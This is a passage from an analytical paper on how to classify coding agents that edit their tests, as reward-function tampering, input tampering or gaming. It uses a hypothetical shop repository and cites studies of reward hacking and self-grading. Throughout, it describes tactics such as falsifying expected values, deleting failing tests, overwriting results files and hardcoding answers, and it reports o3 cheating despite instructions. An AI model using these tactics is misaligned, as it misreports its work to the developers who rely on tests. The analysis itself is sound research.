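Defenders of the view can answer that the reward function is whatever computes the reward, and the visible tests do not compute it here. Everitt and Hutter's definition requires the agent to *influence* the implemented reward function. Edit F may break a condition, because the user may have relied on the agent leaving all tests alone, but it does not influence that function, so it is at most an attempt at reward-function tampering.

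The answer also applies to a grader that protects only some of the tests. If the shop's grader restores tests 1 to 8 and runs the agent's versions of 9 and 10, edit A brings the score to 0.8. Only the changes to tests 9 and 10 are then tampering, even though the agent changed tests 7 and 8 at the same time and for the same reason.

It also matters whether the hidden suite supplies the training reward or only measures cheating. *Countdown-Code* trains the model on the reward from a test file that the model can edit. It uses a second, accurate reward, which the model never sees, only to measure cheating, and counts an attempt as reward hacking when the editable reward is 1 and the accurate one is 0. In this setup, the visible test file is the implemented reward function, so rewriting it is tampering.

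On this view, an observer who sees only what the agent did cannot classify it, because two identical records of an agent's work can receive different labels depending on a server setting. Developers looking for bad habits may reasonably want the same label for both. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists weakening an existing test that the hidden tests do not replace as a warning sign of reward hacking. It also lists submitting changes to test files alone, though it notes that this is usually ineffective. Defenders of the view can accept that such a list is useful and still say that it detects attempted tampering as well as actual tampering.

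### One assertion among thousands

Suppose the suite has 5,000 tests, each of which checks one result against an expected value. The agent's program passes all but one, and the agent changes that test's expected value to match the program's output. The other 4,999 tests still work. It seems odd to say that the agent has tampered with its reward function when nearly all of it is intact, and odder still to describe this edit in the same words as edit C, which makes the whole suite irrelevant.

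The definition sets no minimum size, and a defender has good reason not to add one. Under the pass-rate rule, the edit raises the score from 0.9998 to 1. Under the all-or-nothing rule, which SWE-bench Verified uses, it raises the score from 0 to 1, as much as any edit could. A threshold based on the amount of text changed would therefore exclude some of the edits that raise the score most. In Everitt and Hutter's grid, the agent tampers by changing a single parameter from −1 to +1.

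Querying the function gives a rough way to judge how severe an edit is. Edit C changes the score of every program that did not already have full marks. The change to one assertion affects only programs that give either the old or the new expected value in that case. Both edits are reward-function tampering, but edit C damages the function far more, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much harm the agent has done.

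If an agent renames a test or tidies its layout, every program still gets the same score. An implemented reward function is an object with a certain input-output behaviour, so these edits do not influence it. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the text of the tests *encodes* Θ^R_t, since two different texts can encode the same function. But loosening a test that the agent's code already passes does change the function, because some other program will now score higher. If the user was relying on the tests to stay as they were, that is tampering even though the agent gains nothing.

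This view also faces a difficulty when a few lines of test code read 5,000 expected values from one data file. Changing one entry in that file looks more like giving a program false information than like rewriting the program. A defender would reply that the data file belongs to Θ^R_t for the same reason the test code does: changing either one changes the score that a given program receives.

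## The view that editing tests is tampering with the reward function's input

Another view is that an agent that edits its tests is tampering with the reward function's input. Changing one expected value in a data file looks like giving a program false information, and this view treats edits to the test code the same way. It holds that the reward function is only the fixed rule that turns a test report into a score, and that the tests are the sensor that supplies the rule with information about the agent's code. Everitt and Hutter do not discuss test suites, so this too is a reading that their definitions allow.

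### The tests as a camera

Everitt and Hutter write the reward function's input as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t),

where the state S_t, in the delivery-charge repository, is the shop's code and the charges it produces. The tests play the part of Θ^O_t, because they determine how the code's behaviour turns into passes and failures. The observation O_t is the results file, and the reward function is the scoring script.

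The script never opens the shop's code. It divides one number in the results file by another, so any program with the same two numbers in its results file would get the same score. A reward function that counts the diamonds in a camera picture has the same limitation, since the picture is its only information about the goal area.

The view is most persuasive when the agent cannot change the scoring rule. Suppose an agent could rewrite the tests but not the parser that reads their output, which Terminal-Bench kept outside its tasks. Calling the rewrite reward-function tampering would imply that the agent had modified a function it could not change. It is simpler to say that the agent left the scoring rule intact and gave it false information.

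Edit A changes Θ^O_t by making the four failing tests expect whatever the code returns. The code still meets seven of the specification's ten points, but the results file now shows 10 of 10. Edit B deletes the four tests, which is like turning the camera away from the part of the goal area with the rocks. Edit D overwrites the results file without changing the tests. It fits the model if Θ^O_t covers everything that determines how the file depends on the code, including whatever writes to the file last. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about neural networks that learn to care for others, classifies both a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering in Everitt and Hutter's sense. Neither case involves code, but edit D resembles the falsified report and edit B resembles the hidden observation.

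Edit C, by contrast, makes the script return 1.0 whatever the results file contains. The input is accurate but the rule has changed, so edit C remains reward-function tampering if the user was relying on the script to stay unchanged. This view therefore splits the edits between two categories, whereas treating the whole path from code to score as one function puts them all in a single category.

The input category is itself a mixture. Wang and colleagues, who audited agents that rewrite their own supporting software, sort bad edits by the obligation that each one violates. Three of their seven obligations apply here:

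- A measurement should support the conclusion that people draw from it, which fails after edit A.
- A record should match the value it represents, which fails after edit D.
- Every required item should be present, which fails after edit B.

In tests with planted edits, the best language-model auditors told tampering from harmless changes about 90% of the time, but they named the violated obligation correctly only about half the time. Detecting tampering seems much easier than identifying what kind it is.

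### What the sensor should respond to

When an agent tapes a picture over a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of its lens. If the state includes the picture, the relationship between the state and the observation has not changed. Everitt and Hutter therefore define input tampering by how the observation relates to the *task-relevant features* of the state, such as where the diamonds are, rather than to the full state.

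Test edits raise the same puzzle. The runner executes whatever tests are in the folder and reports the outcome as accurately after edit A as before. If the state includes the test files, the report is still true, because the code does pass the tests in the folder. Edit A counts as input tampering only because the user cares whether the shop charges the right amount, and the report is no longer good evidence of that.

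A footnote in the 2021 paper loosely describes the relationship as the effect that changing a task-relevant feature would have on the reward function's input. In the shop, we can check the relationship by repairing the code for foreign orders and seeing how the results file changes. The table assumes that in edit D the agent's false file replaces the real one each time.

| Edit | Results with the faulty code | Results after the repair |
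|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| A | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| D | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| G | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With the original tests, the repair adds three passes. After edits B and D, the repair doesn't change the number of passes, and after edit A it removes three, so the sensor responds in the wrong direction. After edit C, the repair still adds three passes, which confirms that the damage from that edit lies outside the test file.

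Edit G, which corrects the mistaken test 10, also preserves the response to the repair, and it makes the results match the specification in both columns. Whether it is tampering depends on the range of variation the user intended. A user who wanted the tests to track the specification could accept the change, but if the user told the agent to leave every test alone, they presumably intended no variation, so even this correction falls outside the range.

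### Measurement tampering

The closest published idea to this view is measurement tampering, which Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). The paper describes developers who cannot observe the outcome they want, so they train a model on several indirect measurements of it. One of its examples is a code model that gets its reward from unit tests and forces them to pass instead of completing the task.

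Their definition has two conditions that the 2021 definition of input tampering lacks. The AI must purposefully interfere with several measurements at once to make a bad result look good, and the measurements must be robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance. Edit A could meet these conditions, since it falsifies three tests at once. Changing a single assertion among 5,000 would not obviously meet them, although it could gain just as much reward under an all-or-nothing rule.

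Roger and colleagues classify measurement tampering by what the stated reward is for. If it is for a diamond being in a vault, they say, an AI that fakes the measurements has tampered with the reward function's inputs. If it is for the *appearance* of a diamond, the AI has exploited a badly chosen goal, which is gaming. (Everitt and Hutter themselves call input tampering a kind of gaming.) Likewise, in the shop example, edit A falsifies the inputs if the task promises reward for meeting the specification. If the task promises reward for passing whatever tests are in the folder, edit A only exploits the wording.

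The paper's experiments test whether a model trained to predict measurements can also learn to tell real successes from fake ones, without any examples labelled as fake. One of the four datasets concerns code. Each example contains a problem description, five to ten test cases and a Python function. The measurements are the test results, and the model has to work out whether the function is correct. In a fake success, every test passes but the function is wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and the tests check only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

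No technique did better on this dataset than the simplest baselines. The researchers think this is mainly because the models were poor at predicting the test results. The dataset also provides little evidence about test edits, because nobody edited its tests, which are just too weak to catch the error.

Another of the datasets is closer to a test edit, although it concerns a toy vault. Short Python programs may remove a diamond from the vault, and three measurements report the shine, hardness and printed contents of what remains. In one example, the code replaces two of the reporting functions so that they always give the answer expected of a diamond. It then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, which passes the unmodified hardness measurement. Replacing the functions changes how the report relates to the vault, as edit A changes how the results file relates to the shop's code. Four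 techniques performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers, but the programs were artificial, and the researchers, not an AI seeking reward, wrote the tampering.

The contrast between the two datasets weakens the camera analogy. If two cameras film the same diamond and only one shows it, something is wrong, and one of the more successful techniques looks for this kind of disagreement. But an ordinary faulty program passes some tests and fails others. The shop's ten tests check ten separate points, so a mixed result is no evidence of tampering. After edit A, there is no second test of the same point to contradict the first.

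### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades itself is an extreme case of an agent that controls the reward function's input. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies what happens when a model's grade for its own answer becomes its reward. The paper uses "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

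In their formal model, the implemented reward depends only on an observation o, while the intended reward depends on the true state. The probability of each observation is O(o | s′, a), where s′ is the new state and a is the action. An action is task-focused if it affects the observation only by changing the state, so that O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′). Writing better code is task-focused, but overwriting the results file is not, because it changes the observation without changing the code.

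Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model makes three assumptions. Some manipulating action always yields an expected reward of 1, task-focused actions yield at most r_task, which is less than 1, and the manipulating action is available in every state. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. An agent that manipulates at every step gets

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

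which is the most that anyone could get. If it instead starts with a task-focused action and then does as well as possible, it gets at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ).

The difference is at least 1 − r_task, so manipulation is always strictly better. This follows almost directly from the assumptions.

For a coding agent, the important assumption is that r_task is below 1. If the best program the agent can write passes nine of the ten tests, falsifying the results raises its reward by at least 0.1. But if it can write a program that passes every test, it earns 1 without touching the results, and the lemma no longer applies. In the shop, that program would have to charge 5 euros on an order of exactly 50 euros, because test 10 wrongly requires it. Writing that program is still formally a task-focused action, even though it makes the code worse.

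Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an external check supplied the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

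The effect was largest on summaries. When its own grade was the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. With external checking, both were about 0.20. Across the experiments, self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The link to reward can therefore account for only about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation on film reviews was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

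The designers asked these models for a grade and used it as the reward. The models had no files or tests to edit, so the closest match is edit E, in which the user asks the agent to write the tests and the agent writes ten that always pass. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to inflate an input it was asked to supply. It doesn't show whether the same training would teach a model to falsify an input it was supposed to leave alone.

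### Readable tests and unreadable correctness

The main objection to treating tests as a sensor is that tests are easy to query, since anyone can read them and run them on any program. Everitt and Hutter describe the relation between the world and the reward function's input as harder to query. By this criterion, the tests belong to the reward function.

Defenders of the sensor view can reply that the objection is about the wrong relation. It is easy to find out whether a given program passes the tests, but the user cares about how passing the tests relates to being correct, and finding that out requires knowing which programs are correct. We could run the shop's suite on a million programs without learning that test 10 is wrong, because we have to read the specification to find that out. Even Roger and colleagues had to settle for an imperfect standard of correctness. For most of their coding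 problems, they treated GPT-4's solutions as correct and accepted an error rate of up to 5%.

Research on coding agents supports the reply's factual claim. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a case in which tests passed only because the agent had created a replacement for a missing dependency, meaning outside software that the project needs. It also discusses SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 systems programming tasks that compares how often agents pass visible tests of individual features with how often they pass hidden tests of the features working together. The gap between the two pass rates shows that visible tests can be a poor guide to whether the software works, even when nobody has tampered with them.

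But if difficulty in judging correctness made a test suite a sensor, every flawed reward function would be a sensor too. Any implemented reward function is hard to check against what the user wants, and Everitt and Hutter already allow for a mismatch between the implemented function and the intended one. Test 10 can simply be an error in the implemented function. The objection therefore stands for the shop's ten tests, which only run code in the same folder.

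This objection is weaker for tests that depend on something outside the folder. Suppose an eleventh test fetches the day's exchange rate from a bank's server and checks a charge in dollars. Unlike the other ten, this test is hard to query, because finding out what result it would give at a different rate requires changing the server or building a good simulation of it. An agent that makes the test read a made-up rate from a local file is doing something very like taping a picture over a camera lens.

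## The view that many test edits are not reward tampering

Under both readings so far, an agent that edits its tests has tampered with something, and the readings differ only on what it tampered with. This may be wrong for any of three reasons. The agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring system without changing the system, there may be no reward for the edit to affect, or the user may never have relied on the tests staying as they were.

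### Exploiting a flaw in the scoring system

Suppose the developers of the shop's scoring system built it to run every test it finds in the repository, so that it picks up new tests as the project grows. The agent leaves the ten existing tests alone and adds thirty that always pass. The results file now shows 36 of 40 tests passing, and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The system has worked as designed. The developers' mistake was to let the agent decide which tests the system runs, and the agent took advantage of it. Anyone who finds this description convincing can extend it to edit A, which falsifies expected values, and to edit B, which deletes the failing tests, because in both cases the system still runs whatever it finds.

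Real scoring systems can have the same flaw. According to *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on detecting and deterring cheating by coding agents, benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, and a cheating agent controls its contents.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour gaming. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes it as exploiting an unintended loophole in the reward specification. In one of the paper's grid environments, a boat earns 3 points whenever it moves clockwise onto a tile marked with an arrow. It can collect as much reward by stepping back and forth on one such tile as by sailing round the track. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts gaming with tampering, and lists the feedback, the observation, the code and the machine register that holds the reward as possible targets of tampering.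 Everitt and Hutter made the same distinction in 2019. Under it, the boat is gaming because it doesn't interfere with its reward process.

For a coding agent, the closest equivalent to the boat is a program that recognises the inputs in the ten tests and returns the expected values from a list. It passes every test, including the mistaken test 10, but would be useless to a customer. The tests, the scoring script and the results file work as before, so this is gaming rather than tampering.

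Whether edits A and B belong with that program depends on how much of the training system counts as the reward process. The gaming argument treats the tests as part of what the process evaluates, like the code. But the same argument works for edit C, which makes the scoring script always return 1.0. If the training system runs whatever script it finds and accepts its output, then edit C also exploits a flaw in a system that works as designed. Even an agent that overwrote the register holding its reward would be exploiting a system that accepts whatever value the register holds. If we always define the process broadly enough, nothing counts as tampering. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the distinction "somewhat imprecise" for a related reason. If the state captures the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle prohibit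 every form of it, and tampering would become one more kind of behaviour that the function scores.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a different distinction, between cases where the reward signal itself is flawed and cases where the reward makes sense but the environment lacks a constraint that its designers assumed. Edit A looks like the second kind, since scoring code by the fraction of tests it passes is reasonable if the tests are locked. The thirty added tests could be either kind, because one can fault the rule for rewarding easy tests or the environment for letting the agent add them. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the constraints specify the task together.

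A test edit can also be both gaming and tampering. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter describe RF-input tampering as a variety of gaming in which a falsified input fools the reward function. In another environment from 2017, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Leike and colleagues called this a slightly different form of gaming. A year later, interference with the observation was listed as a way to tamper. Under the 2021 definitions, the bucket is both gaming and tampering. Tom Everitt co-wrote both the 2017 and 2021 papers.

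To show that an edit is gaming and not tampering, then, one has to show that the relationship between the code and the test results stayed within the range the user intended. The program with the list of answers meets this condition, because the tests still give any program the same results as before. Edit A almost certainly doesn't, because repairing the code for foreign orders now lowers the number of passes. The thirty added tests are a borderline case. The same repair used to raise the score by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. It still raises the score, but only by 0.075, from 36 of 40 to 39 of 40. Whether that is too little depends on what the developers intended when they let the agent add tests, so the gaming argument can't settle the matter alone.

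### Edits with no reward to affect

The path rule applies only when there is a reward at the end of the path. In the case of the developer whose assistant deleted a test file in ordinary use, a diagram of the session has a decision node for the assistant's actions and chance nodes for the code, the tests and the developer's opinion of the work. It has no utility node, so there was no reward to tamper with. If a product trains on its users' reactions, there is a reward, but the path to it runs through the developer's opinion, and deleting tests seems a poor way to improve that.

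The score on a benchmark evaluation need not be a reward. METR notes in a footnote to its report on reward hacking that the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. In a diagram of such an evaluation, the score is an ordinary chance node that may affect what METR publishes but doesn't affect anything the model receives.

If one draws the score as a utility node because the agent is trying to raise it, the diagram describes the agent's beliefs, and the path to reward exists only in those beliefs. Drawing it that way couldn't turn a test edit into tampering with a real reward. There is some evidence that models think of scores as rewards. In reasoning that OpenAI quotes from a test about falsifying a survey, a model talks about maximising its final reward and uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. A model like that might behave as if it were earning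 a reward when it wasn't, so the diagram could help predict a test edit.

In edit F, the reward exists, but no arrow runs from the falsified copy of the tests to the results file. The copy can still mislead the agent and so lower its score. Suppose that in three attempts out of a group of four, the agent sees the three genuine failures, repairs the code for foreign orders and scores 0.9. In the fourth, it makes edit F, sees ten passes, stops work and scores 0.6. The average is 0.825 and the standard deviation about 0.130, so under GRPO the attempt with edit F gets an advantage of about −1.73 and the others about +0.58 each. Training would push the model away from edit F, although nothing in the scoring penalises it directly.

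METR had to classify a similar case, in which an agent that had to solve programming-contest problems in Rust often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming that they were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because the behaviour might come from training, but conceded that it isn't clear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating.

The same footnote contains the usual reply to this argument. METR takes cheating on its evaluations as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did raise its reward. On this account, the model deletes a test file because similar deletions were rewarded in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues make a similar but more cautious claim. They study what they call deployment-time specification gaming, in which a released model exploits flaws in its task, and they say that this *may often*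 arise from reward hacking in training.

Even if this is right, the deletion would be evidence that the model had tampered, or gamed, during training, but it would not itself be tampering. Tampering requires a causal path from the edit to a reward, and a habit only involves a path from past rewards to the edit.

The habit may not have come from rewarded cheating either. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists other possible origins. Models can learn to cheat from training on documents that discuss reward hacking, or even from training in which every outcome is labeled correctly. Well-designed training might also teach a general persistence that turns into cheating when a task is too hard. *The Troy Moment* (2026) also treats persistence as a central precursor, because an agent that keeps trying after it runs out of legitimate options may start looking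 for a loophole. These explanations are partly speculative, but if one of them is true of a given model, its test edits in ordinary use need not stem from any tampering.

### When nobody has said whether the tests may change

According to the third argument, a reward exists and the edit changes how the system computes it, but the edit doesn't break any intended-RF condition. The edit is then not tampering under the 2021 definition, which requires tampering to work by breaking such a condition.

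In the formal model, these conditions are a set C of state-action pairs, each consisting of a situation and an action the agent takes in it. In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a tile for the user, C excludes every step onto a parameter tile. It also excludes walking around the user to avoid a correction, so an agent can break a condition without changing anything.

Suppose, as in the first view of test edits, that the tests are part of the implemented reward function. Edit G corrects test 10. Edit A makes the same correction but also falsifies three good tests.

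| What the user said about the tests | Edit A | Edit G |
|---|---|---|
| They may be changed | Not tampering | Not tampering |
| They must not be changed | Tampering | Tampering |
| Nothing | No formal answer | No formal answer |

In the first row, both edits belong to C if we take the permission literally. The score after edit A is still 0.3 too high, and the user was wrong to expect it to stay meaningful while the agent could change the tests. One might call edit A gaming in that case. But a user who said "change the tests if you need to" might object that this didn't include permission to falsify them, which would move edit A out of C and back into tampering.

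In the second row, neither edit belongs to C. Edit G counts as tampering even though it makes the score right, which may seem harsh, but the grid works the same way. An agent that steps once on each parameter tile ends up with exactly the parameters the user wants and still breaks a condition.

In the third row, the definition can't be applied until someone supplies C, and there are several reasonable candidates. A user who thinks of the tests as a rough draft might leave them to the agent, so that C contains both edits. A user who thinks of them as a record of the specification would accept edit G but not edit A. A user who wants to review every change to the tests would accept neither. The files, scores and causal diagram are the same for all three users, but edit A is tampering for the second and third, and edit G is tampering only for the third.

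The conditions concern what the user relies on, and a user can rely on the agent not touching something for reasons unrelated to the result. A rule about outcomes therefore does not fill the gap. Under such a rule, an edit breaks a condition if it moves the score away from the intended one. This sorts the two edits as most people would, since edit A moves the score further from the intended 0.7 and edit G brings it to 0.7. But the rule would also excuse the agent that steps on both tiles, and edit G even when the user has forbidden it.

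The same problem arises if we treat the tests as a sensor. Whether an edit is RF-input tampering depends on the intended range of variation, and a user who has said nothing about the tests has not stated that range either.

### Who could supply the missing condition

The user is the obvious person to ask whether an edit is allowed, preferably beforehand, because the answer may later depend on how the edit turned out. A user who learns that edit A hid three bugs may well say that the tests were always off limits, and a user who is pleased with edit G may say the opposite, even if neither had considered the question before. Leike and colleagues raised the agent's side of this problem in 2017, asking how an agent with a bucket on its head is supposed to know that this is not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every tomato. Ideally, they say, an agent would interpret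 its designers' intentions charitably, and they point to work in which the agent infers the intended behaviour from the stated reward function and asks a person when it can't tell. If the shop's agent had asked about test 10, the case would belong in the first or second row of the table instead of the third.

The behaviour of other people given the same task can also show which rules are understood without being stated. METR compares models with human programmers, whom it pays more for higher scores, and it knows of only one who has cheated in the way the models do. This suggests that people understand such tasks to forbid interfering with the scoring. The comparison is imperfect because people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally sees.

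An agent's own account is still evidence, but weaker. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also suggests that models may treat some evaluations as games in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. The conditions depend on what the user expects, so the model's answers can show only how a well-informed reader would interpret the task.

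In experiments, it may not even be clear who the user is. *From Rebound to Remedy* deliberately gave its model write access to the test function, so the researchers could hardly have relied on the model leaving it alone, though a person who set the same task in earnest would have. Whether the model broke a condition depends on whose expectation counts, and the 2021 paper gives no rule for choosing between a researcher and the user the researcher is imitating. It may also be unclear whether a message telling the agent it may change the tests came from the user. *The Troy Moment* studies how agents respond to claimed authority when changes to the source code alone cannot succeed. If the user never gave permission, the condition still holds, and an agent that believes the message and edits the tests has tampered under a literal reading of the definition.

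Stating the condition explicitly settles how to label an edit more reliably than it changes the agent's behaviour. METR added four instructions to the prompt for one task and ran o3 twenty times with each. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. Adding such an instruction can therefore turn an undetermined case into a clear breach without changing what the agent does.

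### A definition that needs no conditions

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking without asking what the agent changed or what the user allowed. They write J(π) for the total reward that an agent can expect under policy π. A pair of reward functions, R1 and R2, is *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

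Switching from π to π′ is an improvement under one reward function but makes things worse under the other. Usually one of the two is a proxy, the reward the agent actually gets, and the other is the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two cleaned. If it earns the same reward for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot only picks which rooms to clean. The robot can neglect the kitchen, but it never earns more for a result that the owner thinks is worse.

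In the shop example, the proxy is the score and the true reward is the fraction of the specification that the code meets. An agent that repairs the code for foreign orders scores 0.9, because test 10 still fails, and its true reward is 1.0. An agent that makes edit A scores 1.0, and its true reward is 0.7. Edit A has a higher score than the repair but a lower true reward, so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. This holds whether edit A changes the reward function or its input, and whatever the user said about the tests.

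The definition is less useful for judging a single edit. Hackability is a property of two reward functions and a set of policies, so it tells us that something could go wrong, not that a given agent did wrong. If the agent can only make edit A or do nothing, the pair isn't hackable, because edit A raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0 but leaves the code unchanged, so the true reward stays at 0.7. Edit G also leaves the true reward unchanged, even when the user has forbidden it, unless the true reward includes the user's wish for untouched tests. In ordinary use, there is no proxy to compare with the true reward.

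Hackability is also very common. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random, a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives all policies the same value. Nearly every scoring system is hackable in this sense, with or without editable tests. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but their definition doesn't distinguish it from other cases. The speaker in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* says that people recognise reward hacking when they see it but find it hard to define formally, and proposes another definition meant to capture realistic cases.

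### What "reward hacking" refers to

Part of the disagreement over test edits is about words. Skalse and colleagues define "reward hacking" in their abstract, but the conference that published their paper lists it as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Ward and colleagues use "reward hacking" for optimising a misspecified objective without doing the intended task, which excludes a system that learns the wrong lesson from correct feedback. METR uses it for any way in which a model cheats on a task, and acknowledges that this is a convention. DeepMind (2020) defines the related term "specification gaming" as meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By that definition, deleting a failing test is specification gaming if the request was to get rid of all test failures, but not if the request was to fix the bug, because the deletion doesn't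 meet even the literal specification.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes splitting the term in two. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens when training reinforces behaviour that scores well under the reward function but that the developers did not want to reward. Identifying it requires knowing the model, the function that trained it and the reward the developers intended. *Task gaming* happens when a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, and it can be identified from the model's behaviour alone. Overwriting test functions is one of the post's examples of task gaming. The two often coincide, as when training rewards a model for overwriting its tests. But a model that learns to flatter people because they rate flattery highly is exploiting a misspecified reward without cheating on any task, and the assistant that deleted a test file may have cheated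 on its task without exploiting a misspecified reward.

The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the first of these. It also mentions the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that o3's cheating and lying should not count as reward hacking at all. The argument for the narrow use is that the broad one suggests a cause. Readers told that a model "reward hacked" during ordinary use will probably assume that a faulty training reward taught it to, which the behaviour alone doesn't show. The argument for the broad use is that METR can see what a model does in its evaluations but usually not how another company trained it.

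The author concedes that the post's distinction would blur for a model that works out how its training assigns reward and cares about that reward for its own sake. Such a model would treat getting reward as its task, and would cheat at that task as it might at a programming exercise. The author knows of no model shown to work this way.

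## Why one edit fits several categories

Edit A makes the four failing tests in the delivery-charge repository expect whatever the agent's code returns. There is a case for calling this reward-function tampering, RF-input tampering or gaming. We can't choose between them by looking harder at what the agent did and what it scored, because there are three ways to model the repository that give edit A three different labels but give every agent exactly the same rewards.

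### Three models of one repository

Let c be the text of the shop's code and p the text of its tests. Write f(c, p) for the score, which comes from running the tests p on the code c and dividing the number of passes by the number of tests. Suppose the agent can repair the code for foreign orders, make edit A, do both or do neither. The possible scores are:

| | Original tests | Tests after edit A |
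|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Repaired code | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The bottom-right score is low because the repaired code fails the edited tests 7, 8 and 9.

Everitt and Hutter's notation has three places where p could go. In the *function model*, the state S_t is the code c_t and the reward parameter Θ^R_t is the text of the tests p_t, so the reward is R(c_t; p_t) = f(c_t, p_t). The two columns of the table are then two different reward functions, and Edit A replaces one with the other without changing the state. If the user was relying on the tests not to change, this is reward-function tampering.

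In the *state model*, the state is the whole folder, (c_t, p_t), and the reward function is a fixed program that runs whatever tests it finds there. The table now lists four states and the reward this function gives each. Edit A moves the agent from a state with reward 0.6 to one with reward 1.0. Nobody intended the second state to get such a high reward, so the agent is gaming.

In the *sensor model*, the state is again the code, but the tests are the observation parameter Θ^O_t. The results file is O_t = O(c_t; p_t), and the reward function is the fixed scoring script. The columns are two settings of the same sensor. Edit A is RF-input tampering if the user did not intend the tests to vary so much.

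### Every policy earns the same reward

We can compare the three models by following one agent through all of them at once. Its policy can be any rule, including a partly random one, that picks the next action based on the files the agent has read, its earlier actions and any rewards it has received.

1. At the start, the folder holds the same code and the same tests in all three models, so the agent sees the same files.
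2. Suppose the agent has seen the same things in all three models up to step t. Its policy depends only on what it has seen, so it chooses each possible action with the same probability in all three.
3. The action changes the files in the same way in all three. Saving a new version of a test file has the same effect on the disk whether we call the file a reward parameter, a piece of the state or a sensor.
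4. The next reward is f(c_{t+1}, p_{t+1}) in all three, because the models compute the same number and only name the stages differently. The agent has therefore seen the same things up to step t + 1 as well.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 until the task ends shows that every sequence of actions, files and rewards is equally likely in the three models. The expected total reward, J(π), is therefore the same too:

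J_function(π) = J_state(π) = J_sensor(π) for every π.

An agent that tosses a coin and then either makes edit A or repairs the code has an expected score of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, whichever model we use. Running it a thousand times would give a better estimate of that score but wouldn't help us choose the label. Training doesn't help either, since GRPO works from the scores and would change the agent in the same way in all three cases. The agent's written reasoning doesn't help because writing is one of its actions. An agent that describes its plan as changing its reward function will write this just as often in the state model, where the description is false.

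The sensor model has to give the agent and the reward function separate observations, because the agent can open the test files but the scoring script reads only the test results.

The equivalence covers what any given policy earns, but not how a developer might get an agent to choose a policy. Under current-RF optimization, the agent judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now. In the function model, such an agent would judge edit A by the original tests and expect no gain, but in the state model it would expect a gain of 0.4. The boundary can therefore affect behaviour once somebody has drawn it and built it into the agent.

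### Agents inside their environment

Standard reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent and its environment are separate and exchange actions, observations and rewards through fixed channels. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and a screen, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. An agent in Emmy's position has no well-defined input and output channels.

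A coding agent is a bit like both. The language model normally runs on servers that it can't alter, much as Alexei is outside his game. But the tests, the results file and sometimes the scoring script are in the same folder as the agent's work, and no file is inherently part of a reward function.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) study this in-between case in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that is wholly outside its environment, and move its parts into the environment a few at a time. They find up to six things the agent might interfere with: the reward signal, the mapping that produces it, the observation, the mapping that produces the observation and, for agents whose reward depends on their beliefs, the belief and the rule for updating it.

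This division is finer than Everitt and Hutter's, but it doesn't settle where the tests belong either. Edit A changes the reward mapping if the tests are the reward function, and the observation mapping if they are a sensor. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw the boundary between state and observation is a "difficult modeling choice".

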